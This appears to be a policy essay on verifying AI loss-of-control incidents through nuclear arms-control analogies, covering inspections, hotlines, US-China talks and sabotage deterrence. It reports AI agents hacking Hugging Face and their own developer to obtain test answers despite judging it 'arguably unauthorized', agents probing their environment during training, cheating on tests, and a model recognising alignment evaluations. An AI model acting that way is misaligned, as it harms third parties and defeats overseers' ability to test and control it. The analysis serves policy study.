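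Testers sometimes find such a trigger. The security company CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that a DeepSeek model produced seriously flawed code about 19 per cent of the time in ordinary tests, but 27 per cent of the time when the prompt said the code was for an industrial system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought the increase was probably an accidental result of training on politically filtered material, not a deliberate trap. It found the effect only because it thought to try politically sensitive words.

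The larger gap in testing from abroad is that it can't cover models outsiders have no access to. The model mainly responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part, with weaker safeguards than OpenAI's customers get. A foreign government could have tested every product OpenAI sold in June and still had little warning of the break-in. Foreign governments can't test military systems either, because they have no access to them.

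### Why control is harder to check than existence

One good photograph can prove that a data centre exists, but showing that its operators are in control requires establishing how every copy of a system will behave in situations that have not yet arisen. Even the operators may get this wrong. When OpenAI searched its training records after the incident, it found that agents had been probing the limits of their environment more and more often during one of the training runs that produced the internal model, a pattern nobody had recognised in time.

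Testers with access to a model have the further problem that it may recognise a test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. This makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour in use, although the model may not have behaved better because it considered the possibility. The testers faced this problem even with the developer's cooperation.

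An observer abroad has to rely on the absence of incidents as evidence that a state has kept control of its AI. As with searches for hidden nuclear plants, finding nothing is reassuring only if a problem would probably have shown up. Nobody knows how likely a loss of control is to cause a recognisable incident abroad. The likelihood presumably depends on the system, since searching for test answers gives an agent a reason to go online, while designing chips may not.

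### Telling an escape from an attack

After an incident, investigators need to know whether an AI system carried it out, who was running the system, and whether they intended what it did. Hugging Face, the victim, could answer only the first question. OpenAI answered the others from its own files, which included the agents' written reasoning. One agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and might fall outside the scope of the test. This is about as strong as evidence of an unintended attack can get, but a foreign victim would not have had access to it.

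The agents' behaviour offered outside observers some clues that people were not directing the attack. The agents took test answers, which are worth little to a spy or a thief. Some had obtained the correct answer to their task days earlier but carried on because they believed the test required more. They also interfered with one another, and attacked their own developer at the same time as Hugging Face. An intelligence service would seldom run an operation like that. But hired hackers also choose odd targets and interfere with one another, and foreign investigators could see an attack on the developer only if they were already inside its network.

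They would also have to distinguish the incident from many others. Taiwan's National Security Bureau counted 2.63 million intrusion attempts a day against government networks in 2025, according to Lee. A program that misclassified one attempt in a million as the work of an escaped AI would raise two or three false alarms a day.

It can take years to gather enough evidence to identify a human group and act against it publicly. In August 2026 the US Justice Department seized internet domains belonging to a Chinese contractor group that had worked since May 2018 for a company whose clients included the Ministry of State Security and the army. These contractors at least had a company, customers and long-lived infrastructure that investigators could trace.

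Attackers can also plant misleading evidence. Russian military hackers disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea with software written to look like North Korea's work. Researchers found the forgery within weeks, but the United States did not charge the officers it held responsible until October 2020.

A government caught running an AI attack can exploit this uncertainty by claiming that the system escaped. If a system really did escape, the government may prefer to say nothing, or may find that nobody believes it. OpenAI supported its account by letting METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, independently investigate the models' behaviour. A closed state that claimed an accident would have to open its records in much the same way to be believed.

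### Fallout and software

Radioactive fallout can reveal a nuclear accident to other countries even if the government responsible denies it. The chemistry of the cloud that reached Sweden after Chernobyl was evidence that Moscow could not alter.

A copy of an AI model is identical wherever it runs, its connections can pass through several countries, and whoever controls it can choose some of the traces it leaves. An agent can also attack a computer remotely without leaving its weights there, so investigators have only a record of its commands to study.

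Stuxnet, the software that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, is the nearest thing on record to a state losing control of dangerous software. It spread far beyond the plant, leaving copies that outsiders could study. A security firm in Belarus identified it in June 2010, about a year after the attackers had released an early version. Researchers took the code apart and found that it looked for equipment arranged like Iran's centrifuges, so they could infer its purpose without help from its makers. Reporters have since traced it to the United States and Israel, but neither government has officially admitted responsibility. The states involved did not warn the owners of the tens of thousands of other computers it infected.

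### The 1986 convention

Five months after Chernobyl, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that may cross a border and could affect another country's safety. The state must notify the countries that may be affected "forthwith", directly or through the IAEA. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, and follow up with what it knows about the cause, the amount released and the weather. Each party names a contact point, and the IAEA keeps one open around the clock.

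The state that had the accident decides whether it meets the threshold for reporting. The ruthenium cloud of 2017 was too thin to harm anybody outside Russia, so even if Russia had admitted the accident, it could have argued that it had no duty to report it. Only a voluntary clause covers accidents with nuclear weapons.

After a large radioactive release, a government knows that air filters in other countries will probably detect the release within days, so keeping quiet gains it little and damages its credibility. An AI convention could copy the nuclear wording about contact points and prompt notice, but it would have no equivalent of the filters, so a state that kept an AI's escape secret would have a fair chance of avoiding detection.

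Drafters would also have to replace the physical trigger, "radioactive material may cross the border", which a scientist can check. A trigger such as "a system acted outside its operators' control" would have covered thousands of trivial cases at OpenAI alone, since agents that cheat on tests are common. A trigger that required serious damage abroad might not have covered the Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI calls a "warning shot" for the world, because Hugging Face lost only a limited amount of private data.

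### Hotlines and their limits

A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union was closer to what an AI hotline would need. Each had to tell the other immediately about any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion and create a risk of war. Each also had to give notice if its warning systems detected unidentified objects or signs of interference that could create such a risk. Governments therefore had to report events they had detected but did not understand, as well as their own accidents.

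That second duty would be useful when a state has lost control of an AI system without noticing. If a Chinese hospital network came under attack from agents that seemed to be running in an American data centre, Beijing might know before Washington did. A call could give the Americans their first chance to shut the system down. But it would also reveal something about how well China can monitor American computers, so Beijing would have a reason to hesitate.

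If a government has noticed a loss of control but kept it secret, a channel for reporting it is useful only if the government wants help or fears retaliation more than embarrassment. The channel does not help with deliberate attacks, and the attacker could use it to lie.

A government can also choose not to answer a telephone line. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and China declined, although the two governments had already spent years setting up military lines.

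In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) argues for reciprocal warning, a more modest bargain than limits on what AI can do. In his example, the United States and China would declare very large training runs in advance but continue to compete. Both might accept this if neither expects a small lead to last, because each would then lose more from being surprised than it gains from surprising the other. A country that expected its lead to be permanent would not have this incentive. However, the proposal concerns planned training, and nobody can declare a loss of control in advance.

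### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States proposed an AI incident alert system to China at talks in Manhattan on 20 September 2026. The proposal left out export controls on chips, and Beijing did not say at first whether it would accept (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Within a week the two governments had agreed on the alert channel and a regular dialogue. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026).

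The White House described the deal without saying what counts as an incident, as Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. American negotiators had wanted alerts about incidents that threaten national security. By that standard, the US might not have alerted China to the Hugging Face incident. It could not have done so before 20 July anyway, because OpenAI did not know until then that its own agents were responsible.

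The two sides describe the agreement differently. The White House says both leaders chose the term "super intelligence", while the Chinese text calls the forum an AI dialogue. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that he expected the two governments to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. A week later, EconoTimes reported that China's public summary did not list those topics, and neither government had said who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.

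EconoTimes also cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries need to agree on when to notify each other and how to respond. Otherwise, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with non-sensitive technical information, though he warns that distrust could hinder even that.

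The summit in Shenzhen on 19 November added little that an outsider could check. Trump said that he and Xi wanted "at least minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what the minimum was, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent called the leaders' understanding that military AI decisions should involve humans one of the trip's major achievements, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This understanding is broader than the one President Biden and Xi reached in 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But outsiders tracking a missile on radar cannot tell whether an officer weighed the decision for an hour or approved a machine's recommendation in two seconds.

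The American government has also set limits on where the talks can lead. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, wrote in September that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Three days before the Shenzhen summit, the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips.

The September agreement called for another exchange in November. On 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese business outlet Caixin, still described it as scheduled for that month. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

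## Why states refuse access and what detection achieves

A government may refuse inspectors because it is cheating or because it fears what else they would learn, and outsiders often cannot tell which. Even when outsiders catch a violator, they have to decide how to respond, which has often been harder than detecting the violation.

### Proof and exposure

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that fear of secret cheating, which many theories use to explain arms races, is an incomplete explanation, because a state that wanted to reassure its rival could let the rival inspect it.

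In their model, one state might arm in secret and another watches it. The watching state offers a reward for restraint, such as lifting sanctions, and withdraws it if it discovers the other state arming. Ignoring the lower value of future gains, the first state keeps its promise when

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k.

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given year, τ is the chance that the watchers detect an effort that has not yet succeeded, S is the value of the reward, G is the gain from success, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the cheater's expected loss, since the reward ends when either the new weapon becomes known or the watchers discover the work.

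If λ is 10 per cent, S is 10, G is 65 and k is 1, the watchers need at least a 50 per cent chance of detection each year. If satellites and spies give them only a 20 per cent chance, no deal is possible unless the state allows inspection.

But inspectors also learn things that have nothing to do with the promise, such as how well the army is equipped or where a missile would do most damage. The more they learn, the more their own government stands to gain by attacking or building weapons. This limits how much access the state can safely allow. An agreement that needs at least 50 per cent detection will not work if the state can safely allow only enough access for 40 per cent. If it can allow enough for 70 per cent, any level from 50 to 70 will work.

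In this model, as long as inspections expose nothing else of military value, some level of access always satisfies both sides, even if the temptation to cheat is strong and they distrust each other completely.

### Saddam's bodyguards

In the 1990s, Iraq's Special Security Office both hid weapons work from inspectors and protected Saddam Hussein's life. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on Gregory Koblentz's research, report that almost all the visits Iraq obstructed involved sites sensitive for Saddam's security, including presidential palaces. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

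The theory explains Iraq's obstruction of inspections better than it explains the 2003 war. Coe and Vaynman argue that without this trade-off Iraq would have accepted full inspections and the United States would not have invaded. But Iraq let inspectors back in late 2002, even into a palace, and the United States invaded anyway. Iraq had also spent the early 1990s hiding real weapons programmes, so fear for Saddam's safety was not its only motive for obstructing inspectors.

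The case weakens the common assumption that refusal implies guilt. Suppose a state has a 10 per cent chance of cheating, and 90 per cent of cheats refuse inspectors. If only 5 per cent of innocent states refuse, a refusal raises the probability of cheating to 67 per cent. If 70 per cent of innocent states refuse because they fear attack, the probability rises only to 12.5 per cent.

### Battleships and missiles

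The great powers limited battleships in the 1920s but failed to agree on armies or aircraft. A battleship took years to build in an open dock, so spies and newspapers could check the numbers. Limits on aircraft would have required inspections, because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have revealed how weak its forces were, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard".

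Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but the two countries reached a similar agreement in 1972, after satellites had become good enough to count silos. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range forces covered missiles that were small and mobile, so both sides needed inspections. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. The final treaty limited inspectors' access, and a sensor at a Soviet missile factory showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others.

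These cases fit the theory well, but Coe and Vaynman chose them to illustrate it. Governments also had other reasons to refuse. Leaders may reject limits because they expect to win the race.

### What an AI inspector would learn

AI is hard to inspect without intrusion because civilian and military computing use the same chips. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that arms control is hardest when a technology's military and civilian uses are difficult to tell apart and both sectors depend on it heavily.

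An inspector checking for a forbidden training run might see a company's training methods, which a rival could copy, or learn that an intelligence agency rents part of the building. Plans of the building's cooling and power supply would also help anyone who wanted to bomb it. The Oxford Martin School assumes that armies and spies will use AI for sensitive work, and recommends keeping AI infrastructure away from other secret sites where possible.

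Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be less risky in countries with a free press, at sites that civilian companies own. American AI laboratories fit that description, but their methods and model weights are among the secrets that Washington most wants to keep from Beijing. The United States might therefore find inspections nearly as threatening as China would.

A neutral inspectorate that reported only "compliant" or "not compliant" could avoid the problem in principle, but both sides would have to trust it, and the CIA's infiltration of the Iraq inspections gives them reason not to. Governments could also limit something easier to see. Coe and Vaynman note that the interwar powers could have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, which would have made mechanised armies much easier to control. A cap on all advanced chips would likewise be easier to check than a ban on one use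 of them, but it would also hurt civilian users such as hospitals and film studios.

Better analysis does not necessarily help. Daley argues that it makes violations easier to detect but also lets inspectors infer more about everything else. For instance, an AI program that could recognise a secret training run in a data centre's power records might also work out how large the model was and how often training failed, so a state that had agreed to share those records might then want to share less. Daley adds that domestic opponents of an agreement can use any remaining doubt to demand more access, which would expose even more information.

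### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to inspect some of the doubtful sites. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three inspections a year. The Americans, who had earlier asked for as many as 20, wanted seven.

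Suppose that instruments left 70 tremors a year unexplained, and that inspectors chose among them at random. With three inspections, they would have a 4 per cent chance of visiting the site of a single secret test, and with seven, a 10 per cent chance. If the cheating state needed five tests in a year, the chance of visiting at least one test site would be 20 per cent with three inspections and 42 per cent with seven.

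Whether 20 per cent is too low or 42 per cent is enough depends on how much a few secret tests would matter and how badly the other side wants to avoid being caught, which are questions seismology cannot answer. Daley treats both numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty each government could accept. Moscow also saw every extra inspection as another opportunity for espionage.

The two sides also disagreed about procedures and treaty language, so a compromise of five inspections might not have produced a treaty. In the summer they banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, the only kind that needed inspections. Both countries continued testing underground for decades.

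### "After detection, what?"

Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US arms control agency, thought people were paying too much attention to detection. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), he argued that the risk of getting caught deters a state only if it expects the consequences to outweigh its gains. His 1961 article "After Detection—What?" addressed the same problem.

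Iklé expected little from world opinion, because people forget quickly. He also doubted that an injured country would keep up sanctions if they interfered with policies it cared about more. Even if that country restored the military balance, a violator might still find cheating worthwhile, because it would gain an advantage if undetected and only end up where it started if caught. According to Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*, Iklé called this "heads you lose, tails we're even". To deter cheating, the other side had to be ready to do more than restore the balance, and to accept the burdens of a renewed arms race.

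If *q* is the chance that a violator is both caught and punished, cheating does not pay when

penalty ÷ gain > (1 − *q*) ÷ *q*.

If detectors catch 90 per cent of violators but governments punish only a third of those caught, *q* is 30 per cent and the penalty must be more than 2.3 times the gain to deter cheating. If detectors catch only half but governments punish everyone caught, *q* is 50 per cent, and the worse detectors deter more cheating because any penalty larger than the gain is enough.

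The dispute over Russia's banned missile came close to Iklé's pattern. The United States accused Russia of violating the intermediate-range treaty in 2014 and withdrew in 2019, which freed both countries to build such missiles. NIPP (2026), a research group sceptical of arms control, complains that Washington is usually reluctant to confront violators because it wants to protect the negotiating process. Five years of talks with Moscow fit that complaint, though Washington did eventually leave the treaty.

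Roberts thought in 2001 that Iklé had underestimated how far treaties and international bodies would develop ways to deal with violations. But he also found that states had little interest in punishing violations that didn't threaten them much. For example, East Asian governments did not care much about Iraq, and Middle Eastern governments did not care much about North Korea. A government that does not want to act can also dispute the evidence, which is easy when it comes from another country's spies.

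Leaders may doubt even their own side's evidence. In an essay in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, notes that well after 1949 President Truman still seems to have doubted that the Soviet Union had the bomb. Leaders might be even more sceptical of an intelligence report that a rival had built superintelligence, because there would be no fallout to analyse.

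### What happened to the states that were caught

| State | Exposed | Main response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 1977, preparing a test | Diplomatic pressure | Cancelled the test, built six bombs, later dismantled them |
| Iraq | 1991 | Inspections and sanctions after military defeat | Programme ended; invaded in 2003 anyway |
| North Korea | 1992 | Talks, aid and sanctions | Tested its first bomb in 2006 |
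| Iran | 2002 and 2009 | Sanctions, the 2015 deal, then bombing | No known bomb; uranium stock unverified |
| Libya | By 2003 | Secret talks and a seized shipment | Gave up its programme and let inspectors in |
| Syria | 2007 | Israeli air strike | Reactor destroyed; uranium hidden until 2026 |

The quality of detection does not explain these outcomes. Inspectors caught North Korea's false declaration within months and with unusually good evidence, yet North Korea is the only state in the table with nuclear weapons today. The Clinton administration considered bombing Yongbyon in 1994, but North Korean artillery could have killed huge numbers of people in Seoul. Syria had no comparable way to deter Israel.

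Bombing has had mixed results. Israel's strike on al-Kibar destroyed the only reactor Syria was building, and Syria is not known to have started another. In 1981, Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, which was under IAEA inspection. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has argued from Iraqi sources that the attack pushed Saddam into a larger, secret weapons programme. In Iran, the 2025 strikes damaged the enrichment plants but also ended the inspections that had tracked the uranium.

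Libya's example may discourage other governments from opening up to inspection. In March 2011, days after Western air strikes on Libya began, North Korea said publicly that Libya had been tricked into disarming. The strikes helped rebels overthrow Muammar Qaddafi later that year. A government considering a similar bargain now has to wonder whether the reward for disarming will last.

Domestic political changes mattered in South Africa, and in Syria such changes finally let inspectors reach the uranium. Vaynman's book argues that leadership changes and unrest can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026). Outsiders can seldom plan for such changes, but they can keep their old evidence ready to use when one occurs.

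### South Africa's six bombs

In August 1977 the Soviet Union told the United States that its satellites had spotted a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert. Under pressure from several governments, South Africa abandoned the test, but it went on to build six bombs and part of a seventh.

President F. W. de Klerk ended South Africa's nuclear weapons programme after taking office in 1989. Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola, the Cold War was ending, and his government wanted to escape its isolation. Critics suspected it also wanted to keep the bombs from a Black-majority government. Workers took the weapons apart, melted down the highly enriched uranium and destroyed most of the design documents. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and let inspectors in that November, but de Klerk did not admit to the bombs until March 1993.

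The inspectors therefore could not count the weapons or watch anyone dismantle them. They had to establish that the uranium South Africa handed over was all it had ever made. An enrichment plant separates uranium-235 from the rest but does not create or destroy it, so

uranium-235 in the feed = uranium-235 in the product + uranium-235 in the waste.

The waste is hard to account for precisely because there is so much of it. If a plant has 100 tonnes of waste, an error of 0.05 percentage points in its average uranium-235 content amounts to 50 kilograms, or two significant quantities. The IAEA's first calculations for South Africa showed an apparent discrepancy. Its staff reviewed years of daily operating records from the enrichment plant, studied the waste and interviewed former employees. They concluded that the amount the plant could have produced was consistent with the declared amount.

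After de Klerk's announcement, the agency added nuclear weapons specialists to the team. They compared records of the uranium sent to the weapons factory and the uranium returned from it, examined leftover components and visited former weapons buildings. South Africa let them go wherever they had a reason to look. The inspectors also watched workers fill the test shafts in the Kalahari with concrete.

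South Africa's cooperation mattered because it gave inspectors several sets of records to check against one another, and people who could explain gaps in them. North Korea had offered a similar invitation in 1992, but withdrew it when the IAEA asked to take samples. South Africa also had less to lose from inspections, because its bombs were gone and a visit to the factory exposed little of military value. Its government also badly wanted outsiders to believe it had disarmed. But the destroyed documents left some uncertainty, and the IAEA took until about 2010 to conclude that all of the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use.

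A government that dismantled a secret AI project would have a harder time proving it than one that dismantled a nuclear program. Inspectors could interview the staff and examine the machines, but they could not account for every copy of a file the way they account for uranium, by comparing the amount produced with the amount used or still in stock.

### Deterrence by sabotage

One proposal relies on threats of sabotage instead of agreements. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, argues that no great power could safely let a rival build superintelligence alone. The rival might use it to dominate everyone else, or lose control of it, which might harm everyone. So a state that saw a rival getting close would sabotage the project, and the fear of sabotage would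 discourage both from trying.

They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The attacks would start with espionage and covert interference in training runs. If that failed, they could escalate to open cyberattacks on data centres or power stations, and finally to bombing. Hendrycks and his co-authors think AI projects are vulnerable enough that MAIM already describes the present situation. They suggest making it more stable by spelling out the steps of escalation, building data centres far from cities and using AI to help with inspections.

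Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation questioned MAIM's comparison with nuclear deterrence. Under mutual assured destruction, a country retaliates after an unmistakable attack, whereas MAIM requires it to strike first, based on a judgement about what a rival's research might soon produce. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued that outsiders might miss a breakthrough or notice it too late, and that the spying needed to prevent this could provoke a conflict.

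Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied that deterrence does not need perfect information. Frontier companies have many employees and weak security, so foreign intelligence services can probably learn a good deal about them. Governments could also agree on clearer warning signs, above all a project that lets AI systems improve AI with little human involvement.

This reply is fairly convincing for today's large American companies, but much less so for a closed state's secret project, especially if the project needs few people. False alarms would also do harm. In the earlier nuclear example, only 47 per cent of alarms were correct even with the stronger of the two searches, so a state that sabotaged every project it flagged would hit innocent projects slightly more often than guilty ones.

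Sabotage might not end an AI program either, because a trained model, unlike a reactor, can survive an air strike if somebody has kept a copy elsewhere. A government also cannot be frightened into stopping if it does not know it is losing control of its AI.

MAIM also gives states a reason to refuse the inspections that its supporters recommend. If a rival has announced that it may destroy a data centre, letting the rival's inspectors see the cooling plant is dangerous, even if the data centre is used only for permitted work. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the threat reduces how much access a state can safely allow. Iranian officials accused the IAEA of helping the states that bombed Iran in 2025. The agency rejected the charge, but any government facing a similar threat would have the same suspicion.

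### The case against the nuclear analogy

MAIM is one of many proposals that draw on nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that explicitly draw on nuclear experience. Some specialists think the analogy is overused.

Panda's main technical objection is that computing power differs from plutonium or enriched uranium. Physics largely determines how much nuclear material a bomb needs, so the IAEA could define a significant quantity in advance. But the computing power a dangerous AI system needs also depends on its data, design and training methods. States have monopolised the nuclear material in weapons programmes, while private companies make and own most AI chips. Panda also doubts that AI will have a "Hiroshima moment" that makes its power obvious to everyone at once.

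In a *Foreign Affairs* essay, Christopher LaRoche and Panda add that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog" to the public release of a powerful, general-purpose technology that users can improve. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026), which quotes the essay, criticises the habit of describing AI development as a new Manhattan Project. The wartime programme belonged to the US government, which does not run the leading AI laboratories.

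The political bargain behind the Non-Proliferation Treaty would also be hard to copy. Most members gave up nuclear weapons in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would work towards disarmament. Panda thinks it would be difficult to find an AI equivalent that satisfied the leading countries, those close behind and those with little AI of their own. Participants at a Federation of American Scientists roundtable doubted that anyone could create a full AI equivalent of the nuclear non-proliferation regime, and several speakers suggested starting with smaller steps, such as regular expert talks. LaRoche and Panda argue in a podcast discussion, *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (2026), that countries should govern AI at home before they attempt international frameworks.

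None of these critics calls nuclear history useless. Panda and James McKeon think the comparison still helps with verification, among other areas, and that politics has been a bigger obstacle to verification than technology throughout its history. They also warn against planning only for the worst case, since governments that insist on certainty may end up with no agreement, as happened with underground tests in the 1963 negotiations.

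Daley calls the nuclear analogy "methodological, not strategic". Nuclear history can help people ask what an observer needs to see, what else the observer would learn and whether the warning would come in time, but it cannot show whether the United States and China want restraint. Some Cold War agreements worked because each side accepted that it could not escape the other's weapons. If one side expects to win an AI race for good, that basis for restraint may not exist.
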